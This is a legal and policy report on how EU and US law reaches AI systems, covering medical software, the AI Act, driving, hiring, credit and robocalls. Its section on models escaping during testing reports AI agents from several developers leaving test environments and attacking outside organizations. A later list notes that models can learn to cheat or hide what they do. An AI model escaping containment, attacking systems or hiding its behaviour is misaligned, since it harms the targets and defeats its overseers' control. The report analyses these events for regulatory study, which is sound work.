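In *Snitem* (C-329/16, December 2017), the Court of Justice considered software that only gives doctors information. France required a national certificate for programs that help doctors prescribe drugs. Philips France and Snitem, a trade association for medical technology, challenged the requirement. Philips sold a program for intensive care and anesthesia that already had the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. One of the program's functions compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor was considering and warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses.

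The Court held that this function was a medical device because its purpose was medical, even though the software never acted on a patient's body. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion about antibiotic discs in *Bacto-Unidisk*. Software that only stores or transmits patient records is not a device. If a program has several modules, the maker needs a CE mark only for the medical ones.

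US law has since moved away from this position. A program that warns of drug interactions and shows the doctor the basis for each warning could meet the four criteria in the Cures Act, which would put it outside FDA's authority. Europe has no such exclusion. The Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so a notified body has to assess it. A sepsis alarm like Epic's would need that assessment before a company could sell it in the EU, unless it was an older product covered by transitional rules.

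*Snitem* also limits national governments. Because Philips's program had the CE mark, France could not demand a second certificate. An EU country that finds the European review too weak can't add its own for CE-marked software, the way New York can for laboratory tests.

### Devices and tests that hospitals make themselves

The EU dealt with in-house products by writing an exemption into its law. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make a device and use it on its own patients without a CE mark or a notified body. A parallel regulation does the same for diagnostic tests. The institution must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, and several conditions apply:

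- It can't transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It must make and use the device under a suitable quality management system.
- It must justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs.
- It must publish a declaration that identifies the device, and review experience from its clinical use.
- It can't make the device on an industrial scale.

For diagnostic tests, a 2024 amendment postponed the condition about equivalent products to the end of 2030.

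Unlike FDA after the Texas ruling, European authorities keep their power over in-house tests. They can inspect a hospital, demand its documents and restrict what it makes. The exemption removes premarket review but does not create a jurisdictional gap. European requirements also cover clinical performance, which CLIA inspectors in the US do not check. A European laboratory with an Alzheimer's test would need evidence linking its results to the disease, although nobody would examine that evidence before patients received results.

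The ban on industrial-scale production deals with FDA's worry about large national laboratories. But the regulation doesn't define "industrial scale", and the term fits software badly because a hospital group can make a program once and run it on a million patients.

### Language models and the UK workshop

A maker that accepts device regulation in the EU must first describe the product's intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that this starting point doesn't work for language models. They imagine a tool that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients with suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to examine an X-ray for signs of cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers, although its maker described a narrower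 purpose. They want makers to start from the users, the possible tasks and the hazards, and work back to an intended use. That could improve the review of medical language models, but device regulation would still not cover a chatbot whose maker denies any medical purpose.

Under the UK's 2002 device regulations, a product's purpose also comes from the maker's labeling, instructions and promotional material. British regulators have discussed where the line should be. On February 5, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on language models as part of AI Airlock, a program for working through regulatory problems with real products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the views of patient representatives and people from industry, medicine, government and universities. It is, in its own words, "not an MHRA policy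 position".

Participants discussed two products:

- Numan, a digital health care provider, has an AI health coach called Nu, which it treats as a wellness tool. It plans to add personalized explanations of blood test results.
- TORTUS listens to medical consultations and writes clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest class.

Participants thought Numan's Nu might become a medical device once it used or interpreted a person's own medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it did. Explaining blood tests is close to what OpenAI advertises for ChatGPT Health, so by the same reasoning that product might also be a medical device if OpenAI offered it in Britain.

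It is hard to say when TORTUS's note-taking turns into decision support. A program that selects which parts of a conversation to record as clinically relevant already influences what the next doctor will read. Participants also worried that doctors would come to trust the notes and stop checking them, which would remove the safeguard that justifies light regulation.

Participants thought simple disclaimers, such as a reminder that the product doesn't replace a doctor, were not enough. They thought a model that tells a user "You have this disease" is probably a device, whatever its maker intended. They were less concerned about "You may have this disease", because that wording leaves the decision to the user. This distinction seems weak, because a maker could train a model to add "may" to every answer without making the advice any safer, and a worried patient may not notice the difference.

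More broadly, the participants thought a product's actual functions and risks should decide whether it is a device. The legal definition starts from the maker's purpose, so a British regulator that followed the participants' view too far could lose in court. Participants also pointed out that if the maker of a regulated product blocks answers outside its approved purpose, it can lose users to a general chatbot that doesn't. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. That would remove the competition, but it would also take basic health information away from people who have no easy access to a doctor. Some participants had an interest in the outcome because they sell competing products.

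They also suggested light oversight for health products that aren't devices, including a "Disqualification Statement" in which a maker explains why its product falls outside device law. This statement would at least give regulators and customers something to challenge. But the MHRA could not enforce it, because its enforcement powers don't cover products that aren't devices.

### The AI Act's two triggers

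The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to AI in nearly every field. It sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems and separate rules for general-purpose models.

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. It can also be high-risk if its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, pricing health insurance or triaging emergency patients. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and allow human oversight. A provider can argue that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

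The list in Annex III includes some software that is outside device law. It covers decisions by or for public authorities on eligibility for health care, and risk assessment and pricing by private insurers. UnitedHealth's program nH Predict predicts length of care. A private insurer that used such a program to decide when to stop paying could argue that neither category applied.

High-risk status depends heavily on intended purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, made this clearer by defining a safety function as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also kept an alternative test, under which a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its maker intended. That test helps only when the AI is part of a regulated product, which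 a standalone chatbot is not.

The rules for general-purpose models do not depend on purpose. A company that places such a model on the EU market must write technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company whose model has "systemic risk" must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

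In the EU, a regulator has authority over the models behind ordinary chatbots, which FDA could not safely claim. But the duties mostly concern large-scale dangers. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health, so a model that misled millions of patients might qualify. The industry code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed is narrower. Poor medical advice isn't among the four risks that signatories must always assess, which are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

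### When someone else gives a model a medical purpose

A general-purpose model is often given a medical purpose only after its maker releases it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes that system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original maker is then no longer the provider of that particular system.

Under the 2026 amendments, the original maker must still give the new provider adequate documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and allow technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a disclaimer works better for a developer here than it would under FDA's rules. When a developer supplies its model for use in another company's high-risk product, the two companies must instead have a written agreement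 covering the information and access that the provider needs. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine.

| Who gives the chatbot a medical purpose | Who has the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Its developer, by marketing it for diagnosis | The developer |
| Another company, by building a diagnostic product on it | That company |
| A hospital, by adopting it for its own patients | Possibly the hospital, possibly nobody |
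| A patient, by describing symptoms to it | Nobody |

A hospital that makes a general chatbot its diagnostic tool has arguably changed the chatbot's intended purpose. But medical AI is high-risk only if device law requires an independent assessment, and the in-house exemption removes that requirement. On a literal reading, a hospital that qualifies for the exemption could also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and could settle the question in the final version.

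When a patient asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, nobody has changed the product's purpose in the legal sense. The Act exempts personal use, so the patient has no duties under it, and the developer has only its duties for the underlying model and some transparency requirements. European law therefore leaves open the same case that FDA finds hardest to regulate.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from marketing AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, unless the company has adequate safeguards. A company therefore can't avoid the ban just by saying it intended a different use. No comparable rule covers medical advice. A ban is easier to write for images that almost nobody defends than for health information, which is often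 useful.

### Current dates and powers

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The duties for listed uses were originally due to begin in August 2026. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, and makers can keep selling new copies of them. A company therefore has a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid significant changes, though this will be hard for a developer that often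 improves its software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Medical Device Regulation already applies to medical AI, so the AI Act's delay matters more for software that only the Act covers, such as programs that price health insurance.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into each product's own law. If the EU did this promptly for medical devices, patients would lose little, but until it did, medical AI would have no AI-specific rules on matters such as training data. The July 2026 amendments moved only machinery and left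 medical devices in Section A. However, they require the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit AI Act duties because a product law already gives equal protection.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since August it has been able to require information and access to models, and it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Only 40 of the office's employees were working on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

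The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not for medical devices and other regulated products. If OpenAI offered ChatGPT Health in the EU, the AI Office would supervise it unless it were a medical device, in which case national authorities would.

### Models that escape during testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Without this exemption, developers might need to comply with the full Act for every experiment. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

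That happened several times in 2026. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then revealed that the agents were its own and had been part of an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

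Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sets out the case against applying the Act, which rests on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before placing them on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. A developer that never released the model that escaped could therefore argue that it had no duties for that model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that its application to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

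The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and an escape is an accident rather than a trial. On that reading, a developer has legal duties when it carefully tests a system on real users but may have none when it loses control of an internal test. That result follows from the wording, though a court would probably be reluctant to accept it.

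The Commission replies that the duties for the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of these models as well as from their sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in Europe, so they are providers of at least those models. The Commission's argument is stronger if a released model took part in an incident than if only an unreleased one did. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

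OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but did not report an earlier one, in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report, so it evidently believes the reporting duty can cover accidents during testing.

University researchers may get less protection from the Act's research provisions than these companies do. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish models or code alongside their papers, as many conferences encourage, could be liable under the Act. A small academic model on a public website could therefore be covered by the Act while a far more dangerous one inside a company is not.

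The Commission is now testing its interpretation. By the end of August it had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

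Bloomberg's sources said that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law, and no court has ruled on the exemption.

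Even if the Commission wins, its power to take a model off the market will be of little use against a model that was never put on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit would rather regulators spell out which precautions they can demand, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

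## Do the same gaps appear outside medicine?

US rules on driving, hiring, credit and telephone calls also depend on definitions that Congress or an agency wrote before modern AI, and companies have disputed whether their systems fit those definitions. Complete gaps in authority are less common than with laboratory tests, because in each field some agency or court can already act against someone. The definitions mostly determine which company owes a duty and how much anyone learns about a system before it does harm.

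### Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has authority over "motor vehicles" and "motor vehicle equipment". Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. The states license drivers. This division works badly when software does the driving, because the federal standards deal mainly with a vehicle's parts and state driving tests are for people.

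Regulators rely on an industry scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the software steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is on, at least under some conditions. The level depends on the role the manufacturer intends the driver to have. A car that drives for an hour without a mistake is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for constant supervision. As with the FDA's use of intended use, two systems with similar abilities can be subject to different legal duties.

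California, for example, requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, but not to use driver assistance. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the road in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they weren't autonomous because a person had to monitor them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Tesla has sold its "Full Self-Driving" feature as Level 2 driver assistance, so customers have not needed a permit to use it.

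Regulators have a good reason to treat the two categories differently, since a supervised system has a human backup. But a driver who supervises software that rarely fails may stop paying attention, just as a doctor may stop checking a program's advice.

NHTSA's main attempt to cover both categories is a 2021 order that requires companies to report crashes. Under an earlier version, described in Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a company had to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The current version took effect on June 16, 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA kept the order's basic structure and made some of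 the reporting much easier. There had been speculation that the new administration would repeal the order.

A system's classification still affects what its maker must report. Companies with automated driving systems have to report some crashes that only damage property, while makers of Level 2 driver assistance systems don't. The companies also choose the category when they file, and NHTSA has found that some reported driver assistance as automated driving and others did the reverse. It is working with them to correct the errors, but until it finishes, comparisons of the two kinds of system based on these reports may be unreliable.

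The order is also less secure than a regulation. NHTSA planned to make it permanent through a formal rule, but in 2026 it was still asking the White House budget office to reinstate approval for collecting the reports for three more years. Federal agencies generally need that approval to demand the same information from many companies, and if it has lapsed, a company may have a defense against penalties.

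NHTSA is now testing its authority on a product that no carmaker built. Comma.ai sells a device that owners install in ordinary cars to run openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program. The company canceled its first product in 2016 after NHTSA asked for safety information, then published the software for free. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. NHTSA's authority over motor vehicle equipment probably covers the device, because such equipment includes accessories and additions to a vehicle. The free code is a harder case, because volunteers can modify and share it, and NHTSA may not find a manufacturer to order a recall from.

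No federal standard yet measures how well an automated system drives. In July 2026 the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's rulemaking agenda suggests this work is at an early stage, since NHTSA would begin by asking the public how to assess performance. The entry covers only automated driving systems, so a similar system that its maker calls Level 2 would be exempt from the tests. NHTSA could set performance standards for both, so the gap exists mostly because the agency has not used its authority.

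### Hiring

Three federal statutes forbid most employment discrimination: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. They bind employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. None mentions companies that write hiring software. They also don't require such software to work well, so using a program that rejected qualified applicants at random would probably violate none of them.

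Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to receive and screen applications. Every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday replied that the anti-discrimination statutes didn't cover it because it was a software vendor.

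Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defense in July 2024 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, had argued that Workday was an employment agency, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Lin disagreed. An employment agency "procures" employees, which she took to mean finding them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she held that Workday could be the employers' agent. The employers had allegedly given Workday a traditional hiring task, rejecting applicants or moving them forward, and the statutes don't distinguish between giving that task to a person and giving it to software.

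Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does this. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor wasn't liable as an agent, nobody would be. She called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

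Her ruling doesn't cover every company whose software an employer uses. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections isn't an agent either.

Lin had to assume at this stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not find that Workday's software discriminates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. He may ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges later in the case. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

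One weakness in the agent theory is that an agent normally acts under the control of the person who hired it, while employers can't inspect Workday's algorithms. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that the right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. An employer can turn off a feature, override a result or end the contract. This is a reasonable reading of the general law of agency, which Chang argues courts must apply because Congress left "agent" undefined. But an employer can also cancel its spreadsheet subscription, so the legal difference between Workday and a spreadsheet has to depend mostly on the function the employer handed over.

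Chang also considers software that only recommends candidates to a human recruiter. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendations, but not if recruiters treat them as one factor among several. A vendor's liability could then depend on how its customers use the recommendations, which the vendor may not know. Chang would exempt a developer that publishes an open model for employers to run themselves, because no employer has delegated anything to the developer.

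The government has since withdrawn much of its support for this kind of claim. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April the President ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Neither step changed the statutes, and Mobley's case continued because private plaintiffs can enforce them too. If only the EEOC could sue, the claims would probably have ended, even though the law still covered Workday.

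In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Workday then argued that the age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and that an earlier decision saying it does was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*. According to HR Dive, Lin replied that the earlier decision had not depended on deference to the EEOC, and that she found the agency's longstanding view persuasive anyway. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in July 2026 to let Workday take the question straight to an appeals court.

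In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed, including for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept a disability claim based on the theory that gaps in a person's work history can serve as a proxy for illness. The agent theory has been easier to use in California since October 2025, when state regulations began defining an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated decision system.

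Workday could still win on the facts. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its filings that there is "no evidence" its AI features ever scored most of these people, and that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. It also argues that recruiters made the decisions, so a court could judge its role only job by job. If Lin agrees, the agent theory would survive, but few applicants could afford to sue under it alone. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

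The case also shows that a lawsuit can reveal much less than FDA's premarket review. Workday says it rigorously tests its tools for harm to protected groups, but in June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege covers its bias-testing data, so the applicants can't see it.

### Credit and tenant screening

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to a "consumer report", which is information from a consumer reporting agency about a person's credit, character, reputation or way of life. The information must be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things, such as an apartment. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others, usually for a fee. The definition doesn't depend on how the company produces the report, so a tenant score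 from a machine learning model can qualify.

Two common practices can fall outside the definition of a consumer report. A bank that scores applicants using only its own records of them isn't receiving a report from anyone else. And a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, can say that it sells its files for marketing, not for judging anyone's eligibility. This is close to the problem with intended use in device law, because whether a file is a consumer report can depend on what the seller expects the buyer to do with it.

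In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to bring many data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *CFPB Withdraws Proposed Data Broker Rule* explains. Information such as a person's income or credit score would generally have counted as a consumer report, regardless of how the buyer planned to use it. The proposal would therefore have limited the sale of this information for purposes such as marketing, according to Orrick's *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025).

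Under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025. Its notice, CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), gives two main reasons. The proposal no longer matched the Bureau's policies or its interpretation of the Act, which it was revising, and commenters had questioned whether the Bureau had the authority to adopt much of it. The Bureau called each of its reasons sufficient on its own, so the withdrawal doesn't settle whether the law has a gap here or the Bureau chose not to act. No court ruled on the question. A later CFPB could propose the rule again, but data brokers would quote this notice against it, as laboratories quoted the government's own lawyers against FDA.

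The withdrawal did not affect the duties in the Act itself. Consumer reporting agencies must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. A lender, landlord or employer that turns someone down because of a report must tell the person, identify the agency that supplied it, and explain the person's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. An employer must also get written permission before getting a report, and must show it to the applicant before acting on it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a separate law, requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, at least on request. None of these duties has an exception for models that are too complex to explain.

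The right to dispute errors helps most when a record is factually wrong. A tenant can use it, for example, to correct a report that includes someone else's eviction. But it gives the tenant little help if the record is accurate and the score poorly predicts who will pay the rent. CLIA leaves a similar gap because it doesn't check the clinical validity of lab tests.

Housing law may fill part of this gap. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "make unavailable or deny" a home because of race and certain other traits, and doesn't limit that ban to landlords. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a Black applicant with a housing voucher sued the company whose score had led a landlord to reject her. In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the housing discrimination claim go ahead, even though landlords made the final decisions. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to limit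 its scoring of applicants with vouchers for five years. The court therefore never ruled on whether the score was discriminatory.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, job applicants are suing a hiring software company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state law. Chang suggests that their lawyers chose this route because Eightfold recommends candidates to human recruiters and doesn't reject anyone automatically, which makes it harder to call Eightfold an agent. If a hiring score counts as a consumer report, applicants would have a right to see and correct the information behind it without proving discrimination.

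### Automated calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. It didn't need a new regulation because it was interpreting a word already in the Act. The ruling doesn't help people who phone a company and reach an AI agent, since the restriction applies to calls the company makes.

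The FCC's interpretation carries less weight in court than it did in 2024. Under another statute, the Hobbs Act, companies had a short period to challenge an FCC order in an appeals court. Many judges held that once the period ended, the order also bound trial courts, even in lawsuits between private parties. The Supreme Court rejected this view 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* in June 2025. The case was about unwanted faxes, and the lower courts had treated as binding an FCC decision that a "telephone facsimile machine" doesn't include an online fax service. The Court held that a trial judge in such a lawsuit must interpret the statute independently, while giving appropriate respect to the agency's view.

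A company facing a lawsuit over AI calls can therefore argue that the FCC was wrong about "artificial". People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, so a class action over many calls can cost a company far more than an FCC fine. The company might argue that Congress was thinking in 1991 of machines that play a message, not software that can hold a conversation. That argument looks weak because Congress listed "artificial" separately from "prerecorded", so it must have meant something other than a recording, and a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The FCC's ruling will probably survive, with or without deference, because it is a good reading of the text.

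Other FCC interpretations are more vulnerable. The agency has long treated text messages as calls, but within months of *McLaughlin*, trial judges disagreed about whether texts count as calls under the Act's do-not-call provisions.

The same Act also restricts any "automatic telephone dialing system", but this wording has protected consumers much less well. Congress defined the term as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a system which contacts people from a stored list, without using such a generator, doesn't qualify. Companies can therefore use these systems to contact millions of people automatically without triggering the restriction. If they call with an AI voice, the Act's separate restriction on artificial voices still applies.

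### Which old words reach new technology?

The two halves of the 1991 Act suggest that, in general, old legal terms cover new technology most easily when they describe an effect or an activity, and least easily when they name a type of product or a regulated party. The table applies this rule to the main terms in the four fields.

| Legal term | What it describes | Does it reach the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
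| "Artificial" voice | An effect | Yes, according to the FCC |
| "Automatic telephone dialing system" | A product | Only if it uses a particular technique |
| "Employment agency" | A party | No, for Workday |
| "Agent" of an employer | A party, identified by what it does | Yes, for Workday, at an early stage |
| "Consumer report" | A use of information | Yes for many scores, doubtful for data sold for marketing |
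| "Motor vehicle equipment" | A product | Probably, for comma.ai's device |
| Level 2 or automated driving | An activity, as the maker designed it | Yes, but the maker largely chooses the category |

The first three terms fit well. "Agent" names a party on its face, but it fits if its meaning depends on the function an employer delegates, as Lin held. It is weaker confirmation, though, because almost any label for a party can be redescribed as something the party does. "Employment agency," for example, can be redescribed as finding workers, and Workday fell outside that label because it did something else.

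Some product terms are exceptions because Congress made them broad enough to cover new technology. "Motor vehicle equipment" probably covers a device that nobody imagined when Congress wrote the term, because Congress included accessories and additions of every kind. The Supreme Court's broad reading of "drug" in *Bacto-Unidisk* is a similar exception from medicine. "Autodialer" failed to cover new technology because Congress tied it to one technique.

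The driving automation levels don't fit either. They describe an activity, which should make them hard to avoid, but they depend on the role the manufacturer designed for the driver. A company can stay out of the stricter category by keeping a person in the driver's seat. Data brokers benefit similarly when the law depends on how they expect buyers to use a file. In both fields the wording covers new technology well enough, but the company has too much influence over whether its own product meets the definition.

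These cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the wording often did not decide the outcome. The CFPB abandoned its rule on data brokers after a change of leadership and before any court had examined it. Mobley's claims survived a similar change at the EEOC because Congress had given applicants their own right to sue.

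## Who in the United States has authority over a general-purpose model itself?

No federal agency has general authority over the safety of an AI model that nobody has yet put to a particular use. California regulates the companies that develop the most powerful models, and New York and Illinois will start in January 2027. These state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents. None lets a regulator block the release of a model it considers dangerous.

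### Why sector laws don't apply before deployment

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. The same file can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about a rash. FDA may gain authority when a company offers the model for diagnosis, and NHTSA may when a carmaker uses it to drive a vehicle. Employment law applies once an employer, or an agent such as Workday, screens applicants with it. Until someone offers or uses the model for something specific like this, it has no purpose that a sector statute covers.

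For many harms this is a sensible arrangement, because a model that nobody uses rarely hurts anyone. It works badly for dangers that don't depend on a customer's use:

- Training: a developer can accidentally teach a model to cheat or to hide what it is doing, and no agency reviews the process.
- Testing: a model can attack outside systems while its developer is measuring what it can do.
- Internal use: a company can have an unreleased model write its code and run its research for months, with no customer for a consumer agency to protect.
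- Capability: a model may be able to help a stranger break into a power company, whatever its developer intended. If someone steals the weights, the thief can remove the safeguards.

OpenAI ran into the last of these in August 2026. It announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that the company had paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI set the threshold, decided that Astra had reached it, and chose how to respond.

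### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The federal government came closest to overseeing models themselves in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

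Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for securing supplies for national defense. Section 705 lets the President collect information from industry, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey companies that supply the military.

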